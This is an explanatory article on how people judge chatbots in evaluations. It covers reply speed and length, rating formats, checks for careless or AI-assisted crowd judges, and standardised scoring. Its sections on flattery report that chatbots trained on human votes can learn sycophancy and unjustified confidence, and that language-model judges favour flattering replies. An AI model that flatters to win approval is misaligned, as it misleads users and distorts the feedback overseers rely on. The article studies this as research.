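Among answers that appeared gradually, slower ones did no better or worse in the vote. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), by contrast, participants found slower agents less competent and less engaging, and 25 of the 54 named speed as the main reason for their favourite. The layout may explain part of the difference, because compar:IA shows neither answer until both models have started, so the visitor can't tell which one caused the wait.

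Organisers who want to compare only the text can show both replies in the same way and at the same pace. When both answers on compar:IA were stored ones, the left one won 49 per cent of the time, so the penalty cancelled out. But this approach also hides differences in speed, which people care about. Chen and colleagues found that visitors who waited longer for the first answers were less likely to ask another question. Petrova and colleagues deliberately let judges see each system's speed, which makes their comparison closer to ordinary use but less purely about the conversation. Kirk and colleagues showed only complete replies and left out any that took more than 30 seconds, so a slow model was missing from the comparisons in which it took longest.

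#### Length and position

Kirk and colleagues set their 50-word limit so that length would not sway the ratings and participants would have less to read. The limit affects some systems more than others. X's question about running fits easily into 50 words, but Y's four-week plan, its main strength, doesn't. Even with the limit, longer replies scored higher, as did replies with numbered points, while extra line breaks lowered the score. Length, formatting and a few other features, such as refusals to answer, together explained only 6 per cent of the variation in scores.

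A reply's position on the screen can also affect how often judges choose it. When Liu and colleagues showed two replies, judges chose the first 55 per cent of the time and the second 49 per cent (they could sometimes choose both). With four replies, they chose each of the first two in 34 to 35 per cent of turns and each of the last two in 28 per cent. The effect doesn't appear everywhere. On compar:IA, the left answer won half the votes when both answers were new. Random positions keep the advantage from always going to the same system, but in a small study one system can still come first more often by chance. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend relying only on larger gaps between systems.

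## What judges are asked and what their answers pick up

After a judge has talked to X and Y about running, the organisers can ask how strongly the judge agrees that "the conversation was interesting", ask for a score from 1 to 5, collect a vote on every pair of replies, or collect a single vote on the two whole conversations. The format affects how clearly a difference between the chatbots shows up in the results, and the wording of the question determines which difference is measured.

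### Scores, votes and yes-or-no questions

Rating agreement with a statement is much like giving a score from 1 to 5, and dialogue researchers often call both Likert ratings. Ji and colleagues used seven statements, each naming one quality, while ConvAI2 asked a single question, "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?", answered on a scale from 1 to 4. In both cases the judge has to decide what a 3 means and then stick to it. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argues for votes instead, because choosing the better of two conversations requires no fixed standard. It asked readers which system they would be more likely to come back to.

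Votes don't show how good each chatbot is, though. If both are dreadful, one still wins, and the result looks the same as a vote between two excellent chatbots.

Studies disagree about whether votes between two speakers or separate scores for each are better at detecting differences. Li and colleagues took four chatbots that discussed Wikipedia topics, plus human partners, and compared them in all ten possible pairs. Votes on which speaker was more engaging showed a statistically significant difference (one that chance would rarely produce) in eight pairs, while scores from an earlier study did so in six.

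Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, got the opposite result. They collected 400 conversations of about 30 turns each between students and four chatbots, and paid annotators to read them. The annotators judged eight qualities, such as consistency and relevance, with both scores and votes. Comparing all six pairs of chatbots on each quality gave 48 possible differences to detect. In samples of similar size, the annotators' scores for whole conversations showed 18 differences and their votes showed 6.

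The questions may explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues chose their wording because judges tended to agree on it, and they required readers to pick a winner. Finch and colleagues' readers answered eight questions about each pair and could say "neither", which avoids arbitrary choices but leaves fewer votes to count. Both studies also covered only a few chatbots.

Finch and colleagues also tried asking readers what had happened in the conversation instead of how good it was. For each reply, readers marked whether the chatbot had, for example, ignored the user, contradicted itself or shown empathy. They agreed with one another more on most of these yes-or-no labels than on scores or votes. The labels also explained more of the variation in how the students had rated their own conversations. Conversations in which the chatbot failed at common sense tended to get low ratings, while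 its use of facts made little difference. But the final set of labels took about 15 minutes per conversation, compared with 3 minutes for all eight scores. The researchers suggest using scores to measure overall quality and adding labels to find specific strengths and weaknesses.

### What the wording measures

A yes-or-no question can still favour bland replies. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* describes GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Judges said that 70 per cent of its replies made sense, compared with 62 per cent for DialoGPT, a real chatbot. The Meena researchers therefore also asked whether each reply was specific to the conversation. None of GenericBot's replies were, compared with 39 per cent of DialoGPT's. Averaged over the two questions, DialoGPT scored 51 per cent and GenericBot 35 per cent.

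Small changes in wording can also affect how far judges agree. Li and colleagues tested 13 questions, showing about 20 people the same two conversations for each one, one with a human and one with a weak chatbot. 86.7 per cent gave the same answer when asked who was more interesting if one speaker had to be interesting and the other boring, compared with 69.6 per cent when asked who was more boring to talk to. That gap amounts to three or four people, so the exact figures don't mean much. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove people understood the question as intended.

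Which quality judges are asked about matters more than how the question is worded. In the Wikipedia test, one chatbot looked up articles and chose its responses from a stock of existing replies. Readers picked it over its human partners as the more engaging speaker only 38 per cent of the time, but as the more knowledgeable one 53 per cent of the time, a small lead that could be due to chance.

A judge may choose different chatbots depending on whether the question asks which one they prefer, which seems more human or which seems more interesting. A chatbot might seem more human because it is moody or makes typing mistakes, which few people would prefer. It might seem more interesting because it invents a good story. Asking which chatbot judges prefer avoids favouring any one quality, but leaves each judge to decide what counts.

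### Five formats with the same chatbots

Smith and colleagues compared formats directly, using four related chatbots from Facebook. Their reference version was the large BlenderBot, which had 2.7 billion parameters, was trained on purpose-made dialogue data, and had to use at least 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) in each reply. Of the other three, one had no minimum length, one had only 90 million parameters, and one was trained on Reddit posts but not on the dialogue data.

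Each conversation had six messages from each side. In one of the five formats, judges voted on two possible replies at every turn. In two others, they read a pair of finished conversations, in which the chatbot had talked with either a person or a second copy of itself, and voted on each pair as a whole. In the remaining two, judges talked to one chatbot, answered yes-or-no questions about each reply and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 at the end.

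The questions concerned preference, humanness and interest. To compare all five formats, Smith and colleagues converted the single-chatbot ratings into win rates by repeatedly drawing ratings for two chatbots and counting how often the reference version scored higher. The table shows the reference version's win rates in per cent, with the range across the three questions.

| Format | Against no minimum length | Against the smaller model | Against no dialogue training |
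|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on each reply | 74–84 | 49–55 | 85–93 |
| Vote on whole conversations with people | 77–85 | 56–61 | 54–70 |
| Vote on whole conversations with itself | 73–83 | 55–57 | 61–66 |
| Yes or no for each reply | 52–60 | 52–59 | 60–64 |
| Score for the whole conversation | 58–65 | 60–66 | 70–73 |

Votes showed the difference in length most clearly, probably because judges could see a long and a short reply side by side. Someone rating a single chatbot has nothing to compare its replies with.

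Votes on each reply showed the effect of dialogue training most clearly. Without that training, the chatbot's replies often made little sense in context. A person in the middle of a conversation notices this immediately, but someone reading the whole exchange later may not. The effect of model size was harder to detect, and scores for whole conversations showed it slightly better than the other formats did.

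The win rates are not strictly comparable, however. When judges voted on each reply, Smith and colleagues left out the first reply and counted a conversation as a win if the reference version won most of the other five. This makes a lead look bigger, because a chatbot with a 67 per cent chance of winning each reply will win about 80 per cent of conversations if the replies are independent. The researchers chose this method because it separated the chatbots best.

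When the five replies are counted individually, the reference version gets 75 to 84 per cent against the chatbot without dialogue training, still well above the figure from whole-conversation votes. In the comparison on length, it gets only 67 to 70 per cent, below the figure from whole-conversation votes. The results on model size are less certain. Each figure for votes on individual replies is based on only about 39 conversations on average, so a result near 50 per cent could be off by about 16 points either way.

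Using win rates to judge the formats is also a problem. Smith and colleagues expected the reference version to be better, so they treated a bigger win as a sign of a better format. This is debatable for length, because putting two replies side by side makes the longer one more noticeable, but doesn't make it the better reply in a conversation. In their written reasons, judges who chose the longer replies often used words such as "information" and "detailed", while those who chose the shorter ones used "simple", "short" and "direct".

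The wording of the question made little difference when judges voted on individual replies, but it mattered when they rated one chatbot at a time. The version with no minimum length had the highest share of replies marked as engaging (71 per cent) and the lowest share marked as interesting (35 per cent). In this format, judges saw all three questions together, which may have helped them distinguish the qualities.

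#### When in the conversation, and on which day

In all three comparisons, including the one on model size, votes on the reply to the opening greeting poorly predicted votes on later replies. Against the version with no minimum length, the reference version won 40 per cent of preference votes on the first reply, 67 per cent on the third and 74 per cent on the fifth.

Judges' final scores were more closely related to their ratings of later replies than of earlier ones. Smith and colleagues suspect that people remember the end of a conversation best. If so, a chatbot that starts badly and improves has an advantage over one that does the reverse. But later replies may also deserve more weight, since repetition and contradictions take time to appear.

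Ratings of single chatbots also varied from day to day, perhaps because different crowdworkers were available. The researchers therefore tested all four chatbots at the same time. They also divided the results into blocks of 45 minutes of work. Win rates based on final scores typically varied by 14 to 16 points between blocks, compared with 6 to 9 points for votes on the chatbots' conversations with themselves. The difference is partly because judges could give fewer scores than votes in 45 minutes. Still, comparing scores collected weeks apart is risky.

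### What recent votes contain

Smith and colleagues' chatbots are very weak by today's standards. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* analyses 50,769 votes, each with a clear winner, covering 51 newer models and data up to June 2026. HUMAINE is also the project behind Petrova and colleagues' study. Judges compare two anonymous models on task performance, communication style, the flow of the interaction, and trust and ethics, then choose an overall winner. Prolific sells access to research participants, so it benefits if human judgement turns out to be hard to replace.

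Prolific tried to predict the winner from the conversation, using features such as length, structure and flattery, along with quality scores from a language model. The predictions were right about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy changed by only about a percentage point when a language model read both conversations and chose the winner, even when it was given the judge's past reasoning. Prolific also had a model suggest reasons for people's choices and turned these into new features, but they made the predictions slightly worse.

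Most of the errors came when the two conversations were similar in quality. Judges may have had good reasons that the software couldn't detect, such as whether the advice suited their circumstances, or they may have been nearly indifferent and might have chosen differently on another day. Prolific can't yet tell which, because it hasn't asked the same people to repeat the same comparisons.

The answers to the five questions were also correlated. Prolific used factor analysis to look for hidden quantities that could explain why the answers vary together, and a single factor accounted for 65 per cent of the variance. Judges seem to form one overall impression that influences most of their answers, much like the halo effect among Müller and colleagues' readers.

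It is doubtful that the match between 65 and 66 per cent is more than a coincidence, though Prolific thinks it probably is. One factor would account for 20 per cent of the variance even if the five questions were unrelated, whereas random guesses would pick the winner 50 per cent of the time. If each judge gave the same answer to all five questions, one factor would explain all the variance, but the winner might be no easier to predict.

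The extra questions are still worth asking because in about 17 per cent of votes, the judge preferred the losing model on at least one of the four specific qualities. For example, a judge might choose the friendlier model but trust the other more. In these votes, judges were also slightly less keen to use the winner again, at 4.27 out of 5, compared with 4.52 when nearly all the answers favoured the same model.

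#### How much flattery and length matter

Prolific reports the effects of flattery and length as odds ratios. The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so a 50 per cent chance means odds of 1 and a 75 per cent chance means odds of 3. An odds ratio is the factor by which a change in flattery or length multiplies those odds.

The odds ratio for flattery was 1.33 when one model was more flattering than the other by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between the two sides. In an otherwise even match, that gives the more flattering model a 57 per cent chance of winning. But a flattering model may also win for other reasons. After Prolific allowed for each model's overall strength, the odds ratio fell to 1.12, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of winning to 53 per cent and a 75 per cent chance to 77 per cent.

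The drop suggests that the more flattering models also tended to be stronger. Prolific attributes it to weak models that happen to flatter, but that explanation doesn't fit the numbers well, because weak models lose more often, which should make flattery look less successful before the correction.

Helping people achieve their goal mattered more than flattery, with an odds ratio of 1.28 after the same correction. Longer answers did slightly worse, with an odds ratio of 0.96, or about a 49 per cent chance of winning an otherwise even match. Answers that expressed appropriate doubt also did slightly worse, at 0.91. Language models scored the answers for these features, so the figures depend on how well the models recognise flattery or doubt.

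### Why the studies disagree about length

In Smith and colleagues' tests, the version with longer replies won about two thirds of the votes on individual replies and at least 73 per cent of those on whole conversations, but longer answers had no advantage in HUMAINE. The most likely reason is that replies used to be much shorter. A chatbot that answers in five words can often improve by writing two sentences, but if it already writes several hundred words, writing more may just add padding. HUMAINE's judges praised some models for being "more thorough" and complained about "walls of text" from the same models.

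Votes on compar:IA, the French government's site, support this explanation. *What Wins a Vote?* reports that the median answer there had 691 tokens. Overall, one standard deviation of extra length went with 8.3 per cent higher odds of winning, but the increase was 44.6 per cent among shorter answers and only 6.3 per cent among longer ones.

Length was also linked to ratings in PRISM, despite the 50-word limit. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found that length was more strongly linked to ratings than any of the other 11 features they measured. One standard deviation of extra length was associated with 5.56 more points out of 100. The opening survey asked participants what they wanted from a chatbot but didn't mention length. Participants also tended to see longer replies as more factual and informative, so ratings of factuality can partly reflect length,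 whether or not the extra words are true.

Participants also differed in how long they wanted replies to be. At least 24 per cent asked for longer or more detailed replies at some point, and at least 7 per cent asked for shorter ones. Chen and colleagues found that longer replies raised ratings less among people who had asked for brevity.

Starting length doesn't explain everything, since even long answers on compar:IA gained a little from being longer. The studies also measured different things. Smith and colleagues changed the minimum length of a single chatbot, so they could be fairly sure that length caused the result. The other studies compared replies that differed in many ways. Prolific's "verbosity" measure may capture padding more than the number of words. If people choose a longer answer because it is more complete, their choice counts toward completeness in Prolific's results.

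The number of turns may also affect how people vote. HUMAINE's judges had to complete at least three turns, while most votes on compar:IA came after one question. *What Wins a Vote?* found that bold text was associated with 15.8 per cent higher odds of winning after one question but only 3.1 per cent after several. The figure for length fell less, from 10.9 to 7.7 per cent, and that drop could be due to chance. People also choose whether to continue, so those who do may have different tastes from those who stop.

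### When people reward flattery

Whether people prefer a flattering chatbot depends on what they talk about and what the organisers ask. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people discuss personal topics with three unlabelled chatbots. One supported the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the supportive one, and they tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Asking about advice might therefore have produced a different winner.

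Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a weaker preference for flattery. Their 1,500 participants made decisions about matters such as investments, public policy and sharing money. Some consulted an ordinary chatbot, and others consulted a version instructed to be more flattering. Participants found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable. But the ordinary one was already quite flattering, offering 63 per cent more arguments for the user's first inclination than against it. People may like some flattery without wanting more, particularly when they have a practical decision to make.

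Agreeing with someone isn't always flattery, since the person may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took this into account in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, when they examined three collections of human choices. In votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), the preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one in 28.4 per cent of cases, less agreeable in 19.8 per cent, and equally agreeable in the rest. The gap is 8.6 points, compared with 10.6 in HH-RLHF, a collection of crowdworkers' choices from Anthropic, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

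Some of this preference for agreeable replies is harmless. In the Arena votes, the gap was 14.2 points when users made correct factual claims, but 23.4 points when they made invalid claims about morality or relationships. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to such claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the instructions may be part of the reason. Arena visitors pick the answer they like, while Community Alignment's annotators may think more about values. The people and the questions also differed, so the causes can't be separated.

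### When votes also train the chatbots

Companies use the same kinds of votes to train chatbots. They often begin with a reward model, a program that learns to predict which reply people will choose, and then adjust the chatbot to write replies that the model scores highly. The chatbot can therefore pick up any habit that wins votes, including flattery and unjustified confidence. *compar:IA* warns that many such biases are hard to remove while collecting votes, because they reflect how people judge.

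Training can exaggerate a small preference. A 3-point advantage in an even match hardly matters to one user, but a chatbot can learn the behavior that earns it and repeat it in every conversation. Prolific also points out that a reward model trained on all the votes together would learn the larger effect of flattery, 1.33 instead of 1.12. The reward model's input is usually only the text, without any measure of each chatbot's strength, so it may credit flattery for wins that had other causes.

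A ranking may not reveal a rise in flattery, because the order stays the same if every company's chatbot becomes more flattering by the same amount. When Prolific removed the effects of flattery, length and unfounded confidence, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the original. This suggests that flattery doesn't determine most places in the ranking, but it can't show whether chatbots in general flatter too much.

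To find that out, researchers have to measure flattery separately over time. The results so far are fairly reassuring. Prolific found almost no relation between how new a model was and how much it flattered. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and also found no clear trend. Companies may be correcting for the preference during training, or it may be too weak to have much effect.

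Using language models as judges could increase the bias toward flattery. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), language models chose the more flattering reply in about 75 to 85 per cent of cases, while people chose it about half the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend that anyone who trains chatbots on human votes check how often the users' claims were right, and rebalance the data if replies that agree with wrong claims win too often.

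## Checking the judges and making their scores comparable

In 2018, volunteers talked to the leading chatbots of the ConvAI2 competition through Facebook Messenger and Telegram, then scored them out of 5. One volunteer typed little except "Bye" and gave the chatbot 5. Another had a sensible conversation about dogs and gave 4. Dinan and colleagues, who ran the competition, found that many of the chats were senseless or offensive, or didn't follow the instructions. They had no systematic way to separate these chats from the good ones, so they discarded all the volunteers' ratings.

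Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had also rated the ConvAI2 chatbots, and the organisers used those ratings to choose the winner. Ji and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they write as if the competition had lost all its live results. Paid workers can still be inattentive, though, and Ji and colleagues' own judges had good reason to rush because they earned roughly $1.50 an hour.

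### A deliberately bad chatbot

Each judge talked to five real chatbots and one control system, a deliberately bad chatbot that helps organisers find careless judges. Neither its place in the order nor anything on the screen identified it as the control.

The control system ignores what the judge writes. For each reply, it takes a random line from a collection of conversations and replaces some of its words with a run of words from another conversation. It replaces one word in a very short line, four in a line of 9 to 15 words, and a fifth of the words in a line of 30 or more. When one judge asked how it was, it replied, "I do not have a job. I have broken have a job."

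The judge talks to the control system and rates it in the same way as the real chatbots. Two of the seven statements describe faults (being obviously a machine and being repetitive), so the researchers subtract those marks from 100. This gives seven ratings of the control system and 35 of the real chatbots from each judge. A significance test compares the two sets and gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the judge really rated both kinds of chatbot alike. If p is 0.05 or more, the researchers remove all of that judge's ratings, though the judge can still get paid.

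Other organisers use a test item that they know to be good and keep the judges who give it a high score. But anyone who scores everything highly will pass, and Ji and colleagues say that many crowdworkers try this. With the control system, a judge who gives every chatbot the same score, whether 90 or 10, shows no gap and fails. Judges also don't have to agree with one another to pass, which leaves room for different tastes.

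Checking judges with a single bad item has the opposite weakness. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) asked people to read conversations and say whether the user in each one was a human or a bot, or that they were unsure. It included one very obvious bot and removed 4 of the 20 readers because they failed to spot it or didn't finish the study. A reader who answered "bot" every time would have passed this check.

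Some careless judges will still pass the control-system check. Someone who marks at random has about a 5 per cent chance of passing, and the true figure is probably higher because a bored judge may mark all seven statements low for one conversation. If that conversation is with the control system, the test counts one careless decision as seven pieces of evidence.

#### Who passed

In the first run, 173 of 249 judges passed (69 per cent). When Ji and colleagues repeated the study with the same set-up, only 139 of 248 passed (56 per cent). Chance would rarely produce a drop that large, so the kinds of workers available probably differed between the two runs.

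The check seems to separate two groups of judges. When two judges who had passed rated the same set of chatbots, their ratings most often had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7. Among judges who had failed, the correlations were spread almost evenly. If the calculation included the control system, part of the agreement may come from that, because everyone who passed had rated it low. But judges who passed also wrote more, with a median of 63 words per conversation, compared with 48 for those who failed and 28 in ConvAI2.

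Judges who failed took an average of 7.0 minutes per conversation, compared with 6.5 for those who passed, and the repeat showed the same pattern. A minimum time would therefore have caught few of them. They may have been doing something else at the same time.

#### What passing proves

The check comes from research on machine translation. *Evaluation of Automatic Video Captioning Using Direct Assessment* (2017) used an earlier version, which hid human-written captions and scrambled copies of them among the 100 captions in each task. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (Ul Haq, Castilho and Graham, 2025) used scrambled translations on Mechanical Turk and also repeated some translations, since a careful judge should give the same text a similar score twice. Only 42 of the 225 workers who read the translations and 48 of the 242 who listened to them passed.

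The task was harder because a few wrong words in one sentence are easier to miss than ten nonsensical replies in a row. Workers on the site may also have become less careful since Ji and colleagues' study. Even the judges who passed ranked a human translation below all the machine translations, which Ul Haq and colleagues think is because crowdworkers prefer literal translations. A judge who passes the check can tell sense from nonsense, but may still be bad at comparing two competent texts.

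This limit matters more for today's chatbots, which almost never produce nonsense. A judge who barely reads the replies would still notice the control system, pass the check, and then guess between the real ones. Organisers could use a better control system, such as a small or outdated model, but some honest judges might then prefer it to one of the real chatbots, and the check would remove them for that preference.

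### Putting harsh and lenient judges on one scale

Careful judges can still use the scale differently. After ConvAI2, two people read and scored a sample of the paid workers' conversations with the top two chatbots, without knowing which was which. Both agreed with the workers that Lost in Conversation was better than Hugging Face's chatbot. But the workers had given the winner's conversations an average of 3.29 out of 4, while the two readers' averages were 2.78 and 2.71.

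Ji and colleagues correct for this with a standardised score:

z = (x − m) / s

Here x is a judge's rating, m is the average of all that judge's ratings, and s is their standard deviation, or typical spread. A score of 1 means the rating was one standard deviation above the judge's average.

Suppose a harsh judge and a lenient judge both talk to chatbots X, Y and Z. For simplicity, each judge gives one rating per chatbot.

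| | X | Y | Z | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh judge | 40 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 8.2 |
| Lenient judge | 90 | 70 | 50 | 70 | 16.3 |
| Either judge, standardised | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 | 0 | 1 |

The harsh judge's rating of X becomes (40 − 30) / 8.2 = 1.22, and the lenient judge's becomes (90 − 70) / 16.3 = 1.22. The two judges agree completely once their ratings are adjusted for each judge's own mean and spread.

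Standardising scores helps when chatbots get different judges. If the study had kept only the harsh judge's rating of X and the lenient judge's rating of Z, Z would lead by 50 to 40, even though both judges liked X best and Z least. Standardising those two ratings would put X ahead again. In Ji and colleagues' study, each judge met only five of the ten real chatbots, so some chatbots got more harsh judges than others.

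Standardising also removes some information. A judge who thinks all the chatbots are about equally good might give them 68, 70 and 72, and standardising makes these small differences look as large as the lenient judge's 20-point gaps. Standardised scores also depend on which chatbots a judge happens to meet. A judge who meets five good ones has a high average, so each of the five gets a lower standardised score than it would have got alongside weaker chatbots. Random assignment evens this out over many judges, but not in a small study.

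With over 70 conversations per chatbot left after the check, correcting for judges' strictness made little difference. It swapped the bottom two chatbots in the first run and didn't change the order in the repeat. In ConvAI2, Dinan and colleagues used a different statistical correction for strictness, which also left the order unchanged. Pairwise votes don't need such a correction because judges don't have to apply a fixed standard.

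The standardised scores also give a rough idea of how bad the control system was. Each judge's standardised ratings average zero, but the real chatbots averaged about 0.11 in the first run. If the researchers included the control system when they calculated each judge's average, it must have scored about −0.57. The weakest real chatbot scored −0.243 and the best 0.534, so the gap between the control system and the weakest real chatbot was smaller than the gap between the weakest and the best. An honest judge who met mostly weak chatbots could easily have failed the check.

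### How repeatable the ranking was

The ten chatbots' average scores in the two runs had a correlation of 0.969. Ji and colleagues call this "almost perfectly repeatable". The scores were similar even though judges chose their own topics in both runs.

However, the choice of chatbots made a high correlation likely. Six scored at least 0.15 in both runs, while the other four scored around zero or below. The gap between these two groups accounts for about 84 per cent of the variance in the scores. If the scores in the second run had been shuffled at random within each group, the correlation would still have been about 0.84 on average.

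Within the groups, the ranking was less stable. The correlation among the top six was 0.82, but six chatbots are too few to measure it precisely. The Bi-Encoder Transformer without a persona came first both times, but the Poly-Encoder with a persona rose from sixth to fourth, and the order of the bottom three reversed.

Ji and colleagues also tested every pair of chatbots for a significant difference. The two runs led to the same conclusion for 82 per cent of pairs at p < 0.05 and 84 per cent at p < 0.1. At the 0.05 threshold, about eight of the 45 conclusions changed. In 24 of the pairs, one chatbot is from the stronger group and the other is from the weaker group, and those differences are large enough to show up every time. The eight changes must therefore have come from the other 21 pairs, so the two runs agreed on only about 60 per cent of the pairs that were similar in quality.

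The tests probably also produce too many significant differences, because they treat a judge's seven ratings of a conversation as independent. A judge who finds a conversation interesting nearly always finds it fun as well, so the number of independent opinions is closer to the number of conversations, about 100 per chatbot in the first run, than to the 700 or 800 ratings.

#### The statement about sounding robotic

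For six of the seven statements, the correlation between the runs was between 0.899 and 0.960. For the statement that the judge was obviously talking to a chatbot, it was only 0.646. (The text of the paper says it was over 0.7, but the table gives the lower figure.)

The likely reason is that all ten chatbots were obviously machines. After the researchers reversed the marks, the averages in the first run ranged from 15 to 36 out of 100, while those for staying on topic ranged from 21 to 68. When the real differences are small, chance affects the order more. Readers in Müller and colleagues' study also found it hard to agree on how human a speaker seemed, so the question itself may be part of the reason.

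The low figure is a better guide to results for today's leading chatbots, which are often close in quality. Ji and colleagues' method can reliably separate good chatbots from poor ones for less than $250 a run, but separating two good ones would take many more conversations.

Ji and colleagues don't give the ranking with the rejected judges included, so it is also unclear how much of the repeatability comes from removing careless judges. If those judges mostly marked at random, they would have pulled all the chatbots towards the same score without favouring any, and the order might have been much the same. Removing them would still help by making real differences easier to detect.

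### Warnings during the chat

Organisers can also check judges during their conversations. In HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to check participants' messages as they arrived for single-word messages, repeated copying and pasting, sudden jumps between unrelated topics and attempts to game the system. Flagged participants got advice on how to do better, and those with three warnings had to leave. This affected less than 1.6 per cent of the sample.

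Ji and colleagues rejected 31 and 44 per cent of their judges, roughly twenty times the share HUMAINE removed, but the difference is not a reliable measure of how careful the judges were. HUMAINE's participants came from Prolific, which has a better reputation among researchers than Mechanical Turk, and earned £9 an hour. They also had a chance to improve before anyone removed them. Most importantly, the software checked their messages but not their votes, so someone could write lively messages, ignore the replies and vote at random without getting a warning.

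*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes a stricter version. In a study where people discussed opinions with a chatbot, a language model checked each message before it reached the chatbot. The checker received the statement under discussion and up to six recent messages. It rejected gibberish, unrelated remarks, messages that seemed intended only to raise the turn count, and agreement or disagreement without a reason, but it allowed bad spelling.

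Such rules make conversations fuller but less natural. People often answer a friend with "true" or "no way", and they change the subject without warning. A chatbot that is good at reviving a dull conversation has less chance to show it if the software prevents the judge from giving dull replies.

### Judges who let a chatbot answer

Ji and colleagues published their study before ChatGPT appeared. A judge can now paste a chatbot's messages into a second chatbot and submit the second chatbot's replies and ratings as their own. The control system doesn't prevent this, because a language model can easily detect scrambled sentences and will give them low ratings.

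How often judges paste in answers or use AI depends heavily on the platform they are recruited from. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025, with about 50 people on each. They flagged people who copied questions and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every written answer, or admitted to using AI. They flagged 8 per cent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 per cent on Mechanical Turk. About 41 per cent of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some people may have used several accounts.

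Two other studies of Prolific looked at what people actually did. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke records from 928 participants and found that about 9 per cent had submitted text they couldn't have typed themselves. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched 712,930 submissions from 408 Prolific workers with the ChatGPT histories those workers had agreed to share, and found that ChatGPT had helped with only 1 per cent of the submissions.

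These results are compatible, because Sehgal and colleagues counted submissions of every kind, including many that probably required little or no writing, while everyone in the keystroke study had to write. Sehgal and colleagues' figure may also be too low, because most of the workers used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see. But everyone in their sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, which would push the figure up.

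The closest match to a chatbot evaluation is *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), in which 1,500 people discussed political issues with a chatbot. An AI-text detector flagged 92 of them (6.1 per cent), 79 for their chat messages. It flagged 0.7 per cent of those who wrote fewer than 50 words in total and 18.7 per cent of those who wrote more than 200. Some people probably wrote more because they used AI, but people may also be more likely to use AI when a task requires a lot of writing. Removing the flagged participants did not change the main results.

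Fully automated participants are rarer still, at least outside Mechanical Turk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 providers as automated, but about 16 per cent of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor, while modern chatbots did better than people on the same survey, which suggests that the flagged answers came from older scripts. Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detector, which outside researchers can't examine.

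#### How much harm this does

Suppose two chatbots are evenly matched, and every judge who uses AI picks the same one. That chatbot gets 50.5 per cent of the votes if 1 per cent come from such judges, and 54.5 per cent if 9 per cent do. These are worst cases, because AI systems won't all make the same choice. Shares this small can't reverse a clear lead but could change the order of two chatbots with close scores. At the rate that Xu and Malkin found on Mechanical Turk, the ranking would mostly reflect the preferences of AI systems.

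The conversations would also change. Xu and Malkin found that the suspected AI answers to one open question had a median length of 31 words, compared with 12 for the others, and were more alike. A chatbot that handles long, polished messages well would therefore have an advantage it might not have with ordinary people.

#### What organisers can do

Many researchers have noticed crowdworkers submitting AI-written answers but have no reliable way to deal with them. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. The most common clues were an AI-like style and unusually fast work, each named by 28 of the 44. But speed is a poor clue. Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took longer than the others (a median of about 10 minutes, compared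 with 6), although that difference could be due to chance.

Asking people not to use AI is easy, and none of the 50 Prolific participants whom Xu and Malkin asked appeared to use it, compared with 4 out of 50 without the request. That difference may be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked less well, as at least 27.5 per cent still seemed to use AI and 29.4 per cent gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Keystroke records are more promising for chatbot evaluations because judges type in the organisers' own chat window, where a long message that appears without any typing is easy to spot.

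Ratings and votes are harder to check because they contain no writing style. Sehgal and colleagues found that 52.6 per cent of the submissions with AI help involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, which Prolific's own detector doesn't cover. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose comparing judges with one another. The organisers first have a language model answer the same questions, then group together the items to which it gave the same answer, such as all the conversations it called "good". Within each group, they calculate:

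score = agreement with other judges on the same conversation − agreement across different conversations

A judge who copies the model says "good" every time, so the two kinds of agreement are equal and the score is about zero. A careful judge will notice faults that other careful judges see and the model missed, which raises the first kind of agreement but not the second. In simulations based on real labels, this scoring method worked well against people who copy an AI's answers or click at random, though not necessarily against more elaborate cheating.

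The method needs several judges for each conversation, so it suits finished conversations better than live ones, where each judge has a different chat. It also depends on careful judges agreeing with one another beyond what the model can predict, which may not happen often when they rate how enjoyable a conversation was.

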